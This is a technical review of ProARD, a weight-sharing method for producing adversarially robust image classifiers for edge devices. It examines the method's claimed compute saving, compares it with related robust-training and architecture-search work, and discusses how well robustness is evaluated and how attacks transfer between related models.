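Robustness is much slower to measure than accuracy, which may be why ProARD uses fewer samples. PGD-20 and the two forward passes that check the answers take 42 units of compute per image, while measuring clean accuracy alone takes one. If Mousavi and colleagues used all 10,000 test images, measuring 2,000 students took about as much compute as training one average student with RSLAD for 600 epochs. The three student stages last only 360 epochs, so measuring the students could take more compute than training them, depending on how many students each update trains.

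The predictor's error of 0.7 points is small for a single student but matters more in a search, because the search favours students whose robustness is overestimated. If 1,000 candidates were equally robust and the predictor's errors were independent, the top-scoring student's predicted robustness would be about 2.3 points too high. Mousavi and colleagues avoid reporting inflated scores by attacking the chosen student directly, and they found it about as robust under PGD-20 as separately trained networks. But selecting on PGD-20 also favours students for which PGD misses adversarial examples that exist, and a second PGD-20 test would not reveal this.

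The search accounts for the camera's hardware only through the FLOPs limit. Mousavi and colleagues chose FLOPs because a network's count is the same on every device, so two devices with the same limit get the same student, even if it runs well on only one of them. Cai and colleagues search with a table of measured layer timings for each device, and the chosen networks differ greatly between devices. On a programmable chip designed around 3 × 3 kernels, the chosen network used only 3 × 3 kernels, while on an Intel server processor more than half of the operations used larger ones. ProARD could use such tables too, since measuring layer timings requires no attacks.

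An extracted student may also need new batch normalisation averages, a step the paper does not describe. These averages differ from one width to another, and no one can store a set for each of 2 × 10¹⁹ students. Developers usually recompute them by running some training images through the extracted student. That takes very little compute, but the developer has to decide whether to use clean images, attacked images or both.

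### Earlier searches for robust architectures

Neural architecture search (NAS) automatically looks for a good network design. Several years before ProARD, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2019) used it in *When NAS Meets Robustness* to study which designs resist attacks best. Adversarially training a thousand separate networks would have taken too much compute, so they trained one shared network that contains about 270 million designs.

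Guo and colleagues trained a network that repeats a small module with 14 possible connections. Each connection can hold a convolution, a direct link, both or neither, which gives 4¹⁴ designs. For each batch, they drew a design at random, attacked it with PGD-7 and updated its weights. They then extracted 1,000 designs, adversarially trained each for three more epochs and measured its robustness.

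The average robust accuracy was 50.3%, although many designs did far worse. Designs with more connections tended to be more robust. Given only the list of connections, a linear classifier could separate the 300 most robust designs from the 300 least robust with 98.7% accuracy, measured on the same 600 designs it was trained on. When the number of convolutions was limited, placing them between neighbouring points in the module instead of on connections that skip ahead helped.

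Using these findings, they selected several designs, called RobNets. To find the best one for a given size, they took 50 candidates, trained each for three epochs and kept the most robust. For the most flexible version, RobNet-free, they started with 300 candidates, used a quick measurement to reject those whose internal features changed too much under attack, and trained the remaining 68.

| CIFAR-10 network | Weights (millions) | Clean accuracy | PGD-100 at 8/255 |
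|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 2.3 | 76.8% | 45.5% |
| RobNet-small | 4.4 | 78.1% | 48.1% |
| RobNet-free | 5.5 | 82.8% | 52.6% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36.5 | 86.4% | 46.9% |

RobNet-free had almost six points higher robust accuracy, but lower clean accuracy, than a network with more than six times as many weights. The tests predate AutoAttack, and the robustness gap might be narrower or wider under that attack.

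ProARD keeps the weights of the student it selects, whereas Guo and colleagues retrained the networks they selected. Their statement that the method involves no retraining applies only to their study of the 1,000 designs. The RobNets in the table each went through a full adversarial training run, with 200 epochs on CIFAR-10. Each new size therefore takes 150 epochs of short trials and then another 200 epochs, more than training a standard network of that size once. The search produces a better design but saves no training compute per target.

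ProARD's shared network has to be well trained because users receive its weights directly. A search that retrains the design it selects can use a poorly trained shared network, as long as that network ranks the designs correctly. Retraining does not always help, though. When Cai and colleagues trained their selected designs from scratch, without adversarial examples, the designs were less accurate than they were with weights from the shared network.

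The RobNet experiments also suggest training each network briefly after extracting it. Guo and colleagues sampled designs at random throughout training, as in the approach that failed for Mousavi and colleagues, but three epochs of extra training then made the extracted networks much more robust. Three epochs per target is less than 1% of the 360 in ProARD's student stages. Mousavi and colleagues did not test whether a little extra training would improve their randomly sampled students or their progressively trained ones. The RobNet result is a poor guide to what would happen, because RobNet's designs vary in their connections and ProARD's in their size.

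### Tests beyond CIFAR

All of ProARD's published results are on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Its largest networks are about the size of a ResNet-50, with 25 to 27 million weights. The released code can load ImageNet, but the documented training commands cover only the two CIFAR datasets. Transformers and object detection are still on the project's to-do list.

No published experiment seems to combine attacks, ImageNet and extraction without retraining, though other methods cover parts of this combination. Cai and colleagues extracted networks on ImageNet without further training, but they used no attacks. Guo and colleagues trained a RobNet with attacks on ImageNet, using free adversarial training to save compute. It reached 37.1% under PGD-100 at 4/255 with 12.8 million weights, compared with 36.0% for a ResNet-152 with 58 million. However, they took only the design from their CIFAR-10 search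 and trained new weights for it. Tareen and colleagues ran adversarial tests only on CIFAR, SVHN and STL-10 (96×96-pixel images). On TinyImageNet they trained without attacks, and separate output layers improved accuracy by up to 2.9 points.

ProARD does not seem to have a direct successor as of October 2026 either. The publication page of its first author, Mousavi, lists none, and the research interests given there have moved towards small language models for edge devices.

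Some language models contain several usable sizes. In *Matryoshka Language Model Suites* (2026), each model passes its output to the next larger one, so a single forward pass produces the predictions of every size. Distilling the largest model into the smaller ones needs no extra passes, whereas a ProARD student and its teacher each need their own. With this design, one attack pass might also cover several sizes by raising the sum of their losses, but the resulting input might not be the worst case for any of them. In *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026) tested how robust two models with 7 and 8 billion weights are when inference stops at different depths, but did not train them adversarially.

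## Does the reported sixtyfold saving hold up?

ProARD's published settings do not support a sixtyfold saving from weight sharing. With 50 targets and networks of equal size, its training takes about a 23rd of the compute that RSLAD would need. Including the compute for choosing students reduces the saving to a factor of 11 or 12. The factor can reach 60 if the RSLAD total also includes the compute for a much larger teacher, but a developer could avoid most of that compute without sharing weights.

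### What the claim compares

Mousavi and colleagues report in their results that ProARD cuts total GPU hours for 50 edge devices by a factor of 60 compared with RSLAD, which trains one student at a time. The abstract gives the same factor, but its wording suggests a comparison with random sampling. That reading can't be right, because random sampling also trains a single shared network for the whole fleet. If each epoch took as much compute as one of ProARD's, random sampling would have to run for 39,600 epochs to use 60 times as much compute as ProARD.

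Mousavi and colleagues do not name the GPU or say how many students each update trains. They also do not say how many images they used to measure the students, whether ProARD's total includes those measurements, or whether RSLAD's total includes a new teacher for every device. The factors below, except the 60 they report, are therefore estimates from published training schedules.

### Counting epochs

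Fifty RSLAD runs divided by 60 is 0.83 of a run, so all of ProARD would have to take less compute than training one RSLAD student. Zi and colleagues train each RSLAD student for 300 epochs, so ProARD could use only about 250. Its schedule has 660, with 120 for each of the three student stages and 300 for the largest network, which exceeds the limit on its own.

Epochs are a fair measure here as long as the networks are the same size. By the earlier unit counts, TRADES and RSLAD steps with ten attack steps each take 27 units per image, including RSLAD's teacher pass. With one 300-epoch teacher for all 50 students, and one student per update in ProARD, the saving is

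$$\frac{300+50\times 300}{300+3\times 120}=\frac{15{,}300}{660}\approx 23$$

The separate students may not need 300 epochs each. When Zi and colleagues extended training with ARD, the older distillation method, from 200 to 300 epochs, a ResNet-18 student's accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 49.2% to 49.7%. If RSLAD lost as little from the shorter schedule, 200 epochs per student would be enough for most purposes and the factor would be about 16.

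### How the teacher could produce a factor of 60

The RSLAD total depends heavily on how one counts the teacher.

| Teacher in the RSLAD total | Equivalent epochs | Saving with ProARD |
|---|---|---|
| One for all 50 students | 15,300 | 23 times |
| A new one for every student | 30,000 | 45 times |
| A new one for every student, 1.64 times as expensive per epoch | 39,600 | 60 times |

The last row is an assumption chosen to give exactly 60, but it is plausible. Mousavi and colleagues used a WideResNet-34-10 as RSLAD's teacher, and it has about twice as many weights as their ResNet-50 student. Retraining the teacher for each student could therefore explain the published factor, although a developer would have no reason to retrain it.

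With small students, even a single large teacher can bring the factor close to 60. By the operation counts of Goldblum and colleagues, one pass through a WideResNet-34-10 takes as much compute as about 71 passes through a MobileNetV2. Training that teacher for 300 epochs then takes about 575,000 MobileNet units per training image. Fifty students that share the teacher's outputs take another 411,000. ProARD with a MobileNet of the same size takes about 17,800, so the saving is a factor of 55. If every student runs the teacher for itself, the factor is 114. (ProARD uses MobileNetV3, so these figures are rough.)

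Most of that saving comes from replacing the WideResNet with a MobileNet as the teacher, which a developer could also do when training the students separately. If both approaches use the MobileNet teacher, the factor returns to 23. Zi and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 student can become more robust than its ResNet-18 teacher, so a small teacher can be useful. But their best ResNet-18 student came from the WideResNet-34-10, so dropping the large teacher might make the students somewhat less robust.

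### The cost of measuring 2,000 students

ProARD's total should also include the labels for its predictor, which are the measured accuracies of 2,000 students. If Mousavi and colleagues used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, at 42 units each, the labels took

$$2{,}000\times 10{,}000\times 42 = 840\text{ million units}$$

An epoch of PGD-10 training takes 23 units for each of 50,000 images, or 1.15 million units. Producing the labels therefore took as much compute as about 730 of these epochs, or about 620 epochs of TRADES or RSLAD training, which use more compute per epoch. Adding either figure to ProARD's 660 epochs lowers the saving from 23 times to 11 or 12 times.

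With 1,000 images instead of 10,000, the labels would take the equivalent of only 62 epochs, and the saving would be about 21 times. The measurements would also be less precise. For a student with about 50% robust accuracy, a random sample of 1,000 images gives a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for 10,000. Testing every student on the same 1,000 images would make comparisons more reliable, but the search might then favour students that happen to do well on those images.

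In ordinary training, labelling takes little of the compute. Cai and colleagues measured 16,000 students on 10,000 images each in 40 GPU hours, about 3% of their training time. At that rate, 2,000 students would take five GPU hours. If a PGD-20 attack required 42 times as many passes for each student, and the time grew in proportion, they would take 210 GPU hours.

Cai and colleagues' emissions and cloud prices for the shared network match 1,200 GPU hours, not 1,240, so they appear to leave out the 40 GPU hours spent on labels. This barely changes their totals, but the same omission in ProARD could understate the compute by nearly half.

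A developer with a moderate number of targets could skip the predictor. Testing ten candidates of suitable size for each of 50 targets would take 500 measurements, equivalent to about 155 epochs, and the saving would be about nineteenfold. The chosen students would probably be somewhat worse, because a search with a predictor can consider many thousands of candidates.

Even with all 2,000 labels included, ProARD would take less compute than RSLAD for four or more targets, according to the break-even formula. For three targets, RSLAD takes 1,200 epochs to train one teacher and three students, while ProARD takes about 1,280. For ten targets, RSLAD takes about 2.6 times as much compute as ProARD.

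### More students per update, and smaller ones

ProARD may have trained several students on each batch, as Once-for-All does. Once-for-All trains one, two and then four students per update in its three stages. ProARD's code builds on Once-for-All's, and the commands that Mousavi and colleagues published have stages and phases that match it. In Once-for-All's *train_ofa_net.py*, by Cai, Gan and colleagues, the main phases last 120 epochs, the same number that ProARD's paper gives for each stage. Two additional phases, one for depth and one for expansion, last 25 epochs each.

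If ProARD kept those settings, its student training took as much compute as

$$120\times 1+145\times 2+145\times 4=990$$

single-student epochs instead of 360. Every student needs its own attack, so the additional students share little except the batch of images. The saving at 50 targets would then be 12 times before labelling and 8 times after it. The match in epochs and stage names suggests that Mousavi and colleagues used the older settings, but they could easily have changed the number of students.

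The size of the students matters as well. Let $a$ be an average student's compute relative to the largest network, and $E$ the number of single-student epochs in ProARD's student stages. If the fleet's students and the ones that ProARD trains and measures have the same average size, the saving is

$$\frac{300+15{,}000\,a}{300+(E+620)\,a}$$

The 620 stands for the labels. Without them, the denominator is $300+Ea$.

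| Average student compared with the largest network | 360 epochs | 360 epochs and labels | 990 epochs | 990 epochs and labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same compute | 23 times | 12 times | 12 times | 8 times |
| Half the compute | 16 times | 10 times | 10 times | 7 times |
| A quarter of the compute | 10 times | 7 times | 7 times | 6 times |

The saving shrinks when the students are smaller, because training them separately takes much less compute while ProARD must still train its largest network for 300 epochs. The formula leaves out the single teacher pass in each RSLAD step, but this omission has little effect when the teacher is no larger than ProARD's largest network.

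The saving also depends on how large the fleet's students are compared with the ones ProARD draws. Suppose ProARD's random students average half of the largest network's compute. With 360 student epochs and all the labels, the saving falls to about 5 times if the fleet consists mostly of small devices whose students need a quarter of that network's compute. It rises to about 15 times if the fleet's students average three-quarters. ProARD's paper does not list the 50 devices or their students' sizes, so its own case could lie anywhere in this range.

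### Fifty cheap runs

RSLAD is a compute-heavy baseline. The single-step method of Wong and colleagues takes five units of compute per image, and they trained their CIFAR-10 models for 30 epochs or fewer. Fifty such runs take less compute than training one RSLAD student for 300 epochs. The table gives the compute per training image for networks of equal size, with one student per update in ProARD.

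| Training for 50 targets | Thousands of units |
|---|---|
| 50 single-step runs of 30 epochs | 7.5 |
| ProARD, training only | 17.8 |
| 50 PGD-7 runs of 40 epochs | 34.0 |
| ProARD with 2,000 labelled students | 34.6 |
| One teacher and 50 RSLAD students | 413 |

ProARD takes two to five times as much compute as the single-step runs. Its compute would match theirs at about 120 targets, or about 230 with the labels included. The single-step models are less robust, with at most about 46% robust accuracy in the experiments of Wong and colleagues, so they are a substitute only if the developer can accept the lower robustness.

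The PGD-7 runs are harder to dismiss. On the same fast schedule, PGD-7 reached 50.7% robust accuracy after 40 epochs, and 50 of these runs take about as much compute as ProARD with its labels. That result comes from a PreAct ResNet-18, so the schedule might not work as well for a MobileNet. Distillation also tends to produce more robust small networks than plain PGD training. A sound comparison would set a target robust accuracy for each student, then count the compute each method needs to reach it.

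### What GPU hours and FLOPs hide

GPU hours are close to what a developer pays for, but a ratio of GPU hours means little without hardware details. ProARD's published commands start four parallel processes, normally one per GPU. If one method's total were the elapsed time on four GPUs and the other's were the elapsed time on one, the ratio would be wrong by a factor of four. Nothing suggests that Mousavi and colleagues made this mistake, but readers can't check without knowing the hardware and the number of processors.

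The faster version of *CIARD*, a related method, has a published time of 111 seconds per epoch on an RTX 4090. At that speed, training 50 students for 300 epochs each would take about 463 GPU hours. A sixtyfold saving would leave 7.7 hours for all of ProARD, or 42 seconds for each of its 660 epochs if the labels took no time. RSLAD uses one teacher instead of CIARD's two, so its epochs should be shorter, which would leave ProARD even less time.

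Counting FLOPs avoids the hardware problem, but it leaves out the time a program spends waiting for data from memory. Cai and colleagues extracted a network that needed 1.68 times fewer operations than EfficientNet-B2, a well-known image classifier, at slightly higher accuracy. On a Pixel 1 phone, an extracted network about as accurate as EfficientNet-B2 ran 2.6 times faster.

FLOPs do not show how well a system can use parallel hardware, although Mousavi and colleagues also justify them on that basis. The count is the same whether operations can run at the same time or must run one after another. The number of operations per byte of memory traffic, which Cai and colleagues measure, is more informative. On two programmable chips, designs with a higher ratio completed 70% to 90% more operations per second.

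ProARD's saving may be smaller in GPU hours than in operation counts. A small student with an odd number of channels, such as 133, can leave much of a large processor idle, so halving the operations may not halve the time. Small students trained separately have the same problem, but a developer can train several of them on one GPU at once. ProARD has to finish each update before starting the next, because every student's update changes the same weights.

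### Carbon estimates

Mousavi and colleagues give lower CO₂ emissions as a reason for sharing weights but report no emissions measurements. Cai and colleagues make the same case by citing a well-known estimate that developing one model can emit as much CO₂ as five cars over their lifetimes.

That estimate later turned out to be far too high. Strubell and colleagues estimated that training a large Transformer, a type of language model, with neural architecture search emitted 284,019 kg of CO₂, according to *Counting Carbon* (2023). *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) found that the search's actual emissions were nearly two orders of magnitude lower. The search's developers had compared designs on a small substitute task and scaled up only the ones they selected. *Primer* (2021) cites a corrected figure of 3.2 tonnes, about 89 times lower than the original.

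Counting every trial in a search as a full-size run is much like counting a new teacher for every student. Both multiply a compute-heavy run by the number of times a developer uses its result. The search also reduced later emissions. According to *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, using the design it found saved 48.5 tonnes in training one later model, Meena, or about 15 times what the search itself emitted.

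Emissions also depend on where and when the processors run. *Primer* estimates the emissions of its own search by scaling the corrected figure:

$$3.2\times\frac{1145.8}{1360}\times\frac{1.08}{1.10}\times\frac{0.336}{0.431}\approx 2.06\text{ tonnes}$$

The first fraction compares days of processor time, the second compares the electricity the data centres use for cooling and other overheads, and the third compares tonnes of CO₂ per megawatt-hour. Cleaner electricity reduced the estimate by 22%, and the shorter search reduced it by 16%.

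A very large reduction in carbon can have little to do with the training method. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) describes a 65-fold reduction within two years of the Transformer's introduction. The improved model was only about 1.3 times faster, so most of the reduction came from better hardware, more efficient data centres and cleaner electricity. The data centre's location made a surprisingly large difference.

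Many carbon figures for architecture search are GPU hours multiplied by a fixed rate. *NetAdaptV2* (2021) uses 0.2844 pounds of CO₂ per GPU hour, a rate it derives from one published training run, and nearly all the emissions figures that Cai and colleagues list fit almost the same rate. A sixtyfold cut in GPU hours therefore produces a sixtyfold cut in calculated carbon, so the carbon figure isn't independent evidence of the saving. Measuring emissions directly isn't straightforward. *Counting Carbon* found no single accepted method, and it describes a study in which different tools gave widely varying estimates and consistently underestimated emissions.

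### What a fair comparison must count

A comparison between a shared network and separate robust models should include the following:

- **Targets.** $N$ should be the number of distinct models that the developer would otherwise train, with the size of each.
- **Teachers.** Each side should pay once for any teacher it trains and nothing for one it downloads. Running both methods with the same teacher would separate the effect of weight sharing from the effect of teacher size.
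- **Student training.** The shared run's compute depends on its epochs, the number of students per update, their average size and the number of attack steps. The teacher's forward passes belong here too, unless the students share stored outputs.
- **Selection.** The total should include every student that the developer attacks to train a predictor or compare candidates, with the number of images and attack steps.
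- **Work on each target.** The total should include any fine-tuning, any recomputed normalisation averages and the attack test of every released model.
- **Failed runs and tuning.** A new shared training method may take several attempts before it works. Separate training has similar costs, but an established recipe usually needs fewer trials.
- **A strong baseline.** The separate models should use the cheapest training recipe that reaches the required clean and robust accuracy, measured with the same attacks and perturbation limit.
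- **Hardware and operations.** GPU hours should come with the processor type, the number of processors, the numerical precision and an operation count. Any carbon claim also needs measured electricity use and the data centre's location.

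## Are extracted students as robust as separately trained models?

Under PGD-20, the students that ProARD extracts are about as robust as separately trained networks of similar size. That comparison includes only four fairly large students and uses no attack stronger than PGD-20. The smallest students, which matter most for phones and cameras, remain largely untested.

A ratio of training compute means little unless both methods reach the same robustness, because the last few points of robust accuracy take a lot of compute. Wong and colleagues found that PGD-7 on the fast schedule took about four times as long to reach 50.7% robust accuracy as to reach 45%. If a shared scheme produced models with 45% robust accuracy and the separate baseline produced models with 51%, the lower target alone would account for about a fourfold saving.

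### ProARD's results

Mousavi and colleagues compare the best student from each search with standard networks trained from scratch. The RSLAD networks learned from a WideResNet-34-10 teacher.

| Dataset | Network and method | Weights (millions) | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, TRADES | 23.5 | 84.7% | 59.7% | 52.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, RSLAD | 23.5 | 86.0% | 59.4% | 52.6% |
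| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, ProARD | 24.9 | 87.0% | 62.8% | 54.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV3, TRADES | 4.2 | 80.0% | 52.2% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV3, RSLAD | 4.2 | 81.2% | 54.5% | 50.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNet, ProARD | 5.3 | 80.6% | 55.0% | 50.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, TRADES | 23.7 | 54.6% | 28.7% | 25.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, RSLAD | 23.7 | 55.3% | 29.6% | 26.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, ProARD | 27.2 | 60.1% | 29.4% | 25.9% |
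| CIFAR-100 | MobileNetV3, TRADES | 4.3 | 53.4% | 28.9% | 27.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | MobileNetV3, RSLAD | 4.3 | 54.9% | 29.1% | 28.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | MobileNet, ProARD | 5.4 | 55.3% | 28.6% | 27.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the extracted ResNet is 1.6 points more robust than the RSLAD network under PGD-20, and the extracted MobileNet is 0.4 points more robust. On CIFAR-100, both extracted students are less robust than RSLAD, by 0.6 and 0.9 points. They are also less robust under FGSM, so the paper's claim of equal or superior robustness doesn't hold on CIFAR-100. However, the ResNet gains almost five points of clean accuracy on that dataset.

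Most of these differences are too small to mean much. A single score on 10,000 test images has a standard error of 0.5 points, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 0.7. Only the ResNet's lead on CIFAR-10 clearly exceeds that. Retraining a network with another random seed would add more variation, which the table doesn't show because it gives only one figure for each model.

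The extracted students also have more weights than their baselines, by 6% and 15% for the ResNets and 25% for the MobileNets. Mousavi and colleagues present this as an advantage because the extra capacity can help robustness without adding FLOPs. That is reasonable for a device limited by speed, but on a camera limited by memory, the MobileNet's extra million weights take up another megabyte at 8 bits each. The fair baseline for that camera would be a separately trained network that is also 25% larger.

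Each extracted student was also chosen by a search over many designs, while the baselines use standard designs. Some of the ResNet's lead could therefore come from a better architecture. Training the chosen design from scratch with RSLAD would show how much weight sharing raises or lowers robustness, but the paper doesn't report that experiment.

The RSLAD baseline could probably be stronger. Lee and Chung used RSLAD to train a ResNet-18 to 54.7% accuracy under PGD-20, with a wider version of Chen's network as the teacher. That is half a point higher than ProARD's best student, which has more than twice as many weights. With Bartoldson's model as the teacher, the same method reached only 47.2%. The 7.5-point difference between the two teachers is nearly five times ProARD's lead over its RSLAD baseline.

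### The smallest students

The smallest extracted student in ProARD's table has 5.3 million weights. Mousavi and colleagues also plot the accuracy and robustness of 2,000 random students, but random draws rarely produce the smallest ones. If each of the five groups of layers is equally likely to get any of three depths and any of three widths, only one student in $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, has the smallest depth and width in every group.

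Results from other shared networks suggest that robustness fails first in small students. Wang and colleagues tried a quarter-width network for OATS and found that its clean accuracy was still reasonable but its robust accuracy was "too degraded to be meaningful". They attribute this to the network's small capacity and give no figure. Mądry and colleagues similarly found early on that small networks can fail completely under adversarial training.

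SOLAR's smallest network on SVHN did much better. At one-eighth width it takes up 387 KB, and Tareen and colleagues report 53.1% robust accuracy under PGD-7. A full-width OAT network of the same design reached 62.2% in its most robust setting, so shrinking the network appears to lower robust accuracy by about nine points. This result need not conflict with the OATS finding, which comes from the CIFAR-10 experiments, because house numbers are probably easier to classify robustly than photographs of animals and vehicles.

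Neither paper shows whether sharing weights helped or hurt these small networks. Tareen and colleagues compare SOLAR only with other shared networks, namely OATS and, in training without attacks, ordinary slimmable networks. The baseline for OATS is also a slimmable network. When Yu and colleagues trained networks without attacks, sharing helped one phone network and hurt another. A developer who needs a very small robust model should therefore train one separately for comparison before relying on the extracted version.

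### How far rankings move under AutoAttack

ProARD tests robustness with FGSM and PGD-20, while OATS and SOLAR rely mainly on PGD-7. Wang and colleagues also tested full-width OAT networks on SVHN with FGSM, PGD-20 and MI-FGSM, which repeats FGSM ten times with momentum. All of these attacks follow the gradient of the loss, so a network with a misleading gradient could look robust to them all.

Lee and Chung tested their students with both PGD-20 and AutoAttack, and the results show how much a ranking can depend on the attack. *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2021) provides another pair of scores. Its defence keeps several subnetworks of different sizes inside one network and picks one at random for each image. The table gives one method's lead over another in percentage points.

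| Comparison | Dataset | Lead under PGD-20 | Lead under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAAD over TRADES | CIFAR-10 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| IAD over ARD | CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| RSLAD over TRADES | CIFAR-100 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| IAD over TRADES | CIFAR-100 | 0.1 | −1.3 |
| Random switching over ordinary PGD training | CIFAR-10 | 13.7 | 5.5 |

IAD is a distillation method that relies less on the teacher for images where the teacher's answers seem unreliable. Large leads shrank but remained, while leads of a point or less could reverse. Random switching lost the most, perhaps because AutoAttack makes several attempts on each image and some happen to be tested on the subnetwork they were built for.

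ProARD trains its students with RSLAD, so the comparison between RSLAD and TRADES matters most here. On CIFAR-100, RSLAD's lead over TRADES shrank by 1.8 points when the test changed. On CIFAR-10, it shrank by about as much with the good teacher but by only 0.4 points with Bartoldson's teacher. A 1.8-point drop would put both of ProARD's CIFAR-100 students below TRADES and erase its ResNet student's lead over TRADES on CIFAR-10.

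ProARD's lead over RSLAD may be more stable, since both use the same loss. But they use different teachers, and in Lee and Chung's experiments, the gap between PGD-20 and AutoAttack for ResNet-18 students trained with RSLAD ranged from 1.5 to 4.1 points depending on the teacher. A difference of 2.6 points would reverse the ResNet's 1.6-point lead or more than double it, depending on which method it favored.

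PGD can be a stricter test than AutoAttack. *NEO-KD* (2023) studies networks with several exits, which are output layers placed at different depths so that a device can stop early to save time. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy was 22.8% under a 100-step PGD attack on the average loss of all seven exits, but 39.4% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack is designed for a single output and evidently does not suit a network with several. (The paper reports identical scores for AutoAttack and another attack, Carlini–Wagner, at every exit, so one set may be a copying error.) An extracted student has only one output, so AutoAttack should work normally if the developer runs it on the student itself.

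### The cost of testing a fleet

Testing every student with AutoAttack could take more compute than training ProARD's shared network. The estimate below uses the standard settings, with 100 steps for each run of the gradient-based attacks. An attack pass counts as two units of compute and a forward pass as one. FAB takes three units per step because it also checks each result.

| Part of AutoAttack | Passes for an image that survives | Units |
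|---|---|---|
| Adaptive PGD, cross-entropy | 100 steps | 200 |
| Adaptive PGD, nine wrong classes | 900 steps | 1,800 |
| FAB, nine wrong classes | 900 steps | 2,700 |
| Square Attack | 5,000 forward passes | 5,000 |
| Total | | 9,700 |

AutoAttack drops an image as soon as one attack succeeds, so the images that survive account for almost all the compute. If half of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images survive, a full test takes about 50 million units of compute, roughly 120 times as much as a PGD-20 test and about as much as 37 epochs of RSLAD training. More robust models take longer to test because more images reach the Square Attack.

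For 50 students of equal size, testing adds the equivalent of about 1,850 epochs, compared with 660 for all of ProARD's training. Separate students need the same tests, so the saving becomes

$$\frac{15{,}300+1{,}850}{660+1{,}850}\approx 6.8$$

instead of 23. Including the labels for ProARD's predictor lowers it to about 5.5. Even for a very large fleet, the saving could not exceed about nine times, since each separate student takes 337 epochs including its test and each extracted one still takes 37.

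A developer can reduce the evaluation compute in two ways. Testing on 1,000 images takes a tenth of the compute and brings the saving back to about 18 times, before counting labelling, but each score then has a standard error of about 1.6 points, which is as large as ProARD's lead over RSLAD. The developer can instead run only the two versions of adaptive PGD on every student, which takes the equivalent of about eight epochs per student, and run the full AutoAttack on a few students, including the smallest. This would leave a saving of about 15 times. It could miss a student with masked gradients, so the sample should cover the whole range of sizes. The compute figures are operation counts, and running times would depend on the hardware.

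### Do related models share weaknesses?

An attacker who buys a cheap camera may be able to read the weights of the model it runs, build adversarial images against that model and try them on the same company's servers. An attack transfers when images built to fool one model also fool another. If students extracted from the same shared network have the same weaknesses, images that fool one could fool all of them.

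*NEO-KD* provides the closest measurements, because the exits of one network share most of their weights. It tested a seven-exit network on CIFAR-100, using only the test images that every exit classified correctly. It attacked each exit with PGD-50 and measured how often the resulting images fooled that exit and the other six.

| Training method | Success at the attacked exit | Success at other exits | Ratio |
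|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 77% | 24% | 0.31 |
| Last exit also teaches the others | 75% | 33% | 0.45 |
| NEO-KD | 61% | 20% | 0.33 |

Adversarial images often failed to transfer between exits of the same network, and they transferred best between neighbouring exits. With adversarial training only, images built for the sixth exit fooled the seventh 42% of the time, compared with 13% for images built for the first.

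Teaching every exit to copy the last one raised transfer by almost ten points. NEO-KD instead trains each exit to match the average of its own and its neighbours' predictions on clean images. It also gives each exit a different set of wrong classes to learn from, so their mistakes overlap less. The paper credits this with reducing transfer, but the ratio in the last column is no lower than with adversarial training alone. Attacks transferred less mostly because fewer of them succeeded on the exit they targeted.

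Even if attacks transfer poorly between pairs of models, that gives little protection against an attacker who has all of them. NEO-KD's network had an average robust accuracy of 29.0% across its seven exits against the most damaging image built for a single exit. This fell to 22.9% when PGD attacked the average loss of all the exits. Fu and colleagues found something similar for random switching, where robust accuracy fell from 63.9% to 57.6% when the attack combined the gradients of all the subnetworks.

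The experiments also allow a comparison between related and unrelated networks. The subnetworks come from a ResNet-18 with random weights. A search using PGD-7 attacks decides which weights each subnetwork keeps but never changes their values. Attacker and defender each choose one of six subnetworks at random, so they match one time in six. If a subnetwork has about 48% robust accuracy against attacks built for it, the 63.9% average implies about 67% against attacks built for a different one. When attacks were built for subnetworks from another random network, subnetworks of similar size had 65% to 70% robust accuracy. By this rough estimate, coming from the same network didn't make the subnetworks noticeably more alike in their weaknesses.

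That result may not apply to ProARD, whose students share trained weights and all learn from the same teacher. Fu and colleagues also found poor transfer between subnetworks taken from an adversarially trained ResNet-18, which are more like ProARD's students. But each of those subnetworks went through its own adversarial search and so could develop different weaknesses, while extracted students get no such individual training. *Dynamic Stochastic Ensemble with Adversarial Robust Lottery Ticket Subnetworks* (2022) likewise reports poor transfer between robust subnetworks of different sparsity, and finds that mixing architectures weakens transfer further.

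Studies of compressed models give less consistent results. *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* (2019), a survey, describes an earlier experiment in which attacks transferred between compressed and uncompressed versions of a model, with success depending heavily on the model, the compression method and the attack. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models* (2023) found that attacks built on a ResNet-50 worked about equally well on other architectures and on pruned versions of them. Pruning therefore did not protect those models against attacks built on a different architecture.

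Attacks can also transfer better in one direction than the other. *Robustness and Transferability of Universal Attacks on Compressed Models* (2020) tested universal attacks, in which one fixed change fools a model on many images. Changes built on the full model fooled quantized versions, which store numbers with fewer bits, at least 67% of the time. Changes built on the quantized versions had limited success against the full and pruned models. If the same were true of a product line, an attacker with the server model would be a greater danger to the cameras than an attacker with a camera's model would be to the server.

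Lee and Chung's share of transferable images measures how often an attack on the student also shifts the teacher's output. This differs from attack success because the teacher can still give the right answer, as the useful teachers often did. The figures show that a teacher and student can respond to attacks in similar ways, but not that the same images fool both.

For ProARD, OATS and SOLAR, any claim about shared weaknesses is still an inference. The *NEO-KD* results suggest that a common teacher could increase the transfer of attacks between ProARD's students. In Lee and Chung's results, the teachers that produced the most robust students were also those whose responses to attacks were most like the students', so making each student robust could also make the fleet more uniform. Testing this would require attacking one extracted student, trying the attack images on another, and repeating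 the experiment with two separately trained networks of the same sizes. The separate pair is needed to tell how much of the transfer comes from sharing weights, since unrelated networks also share some weaknesses.

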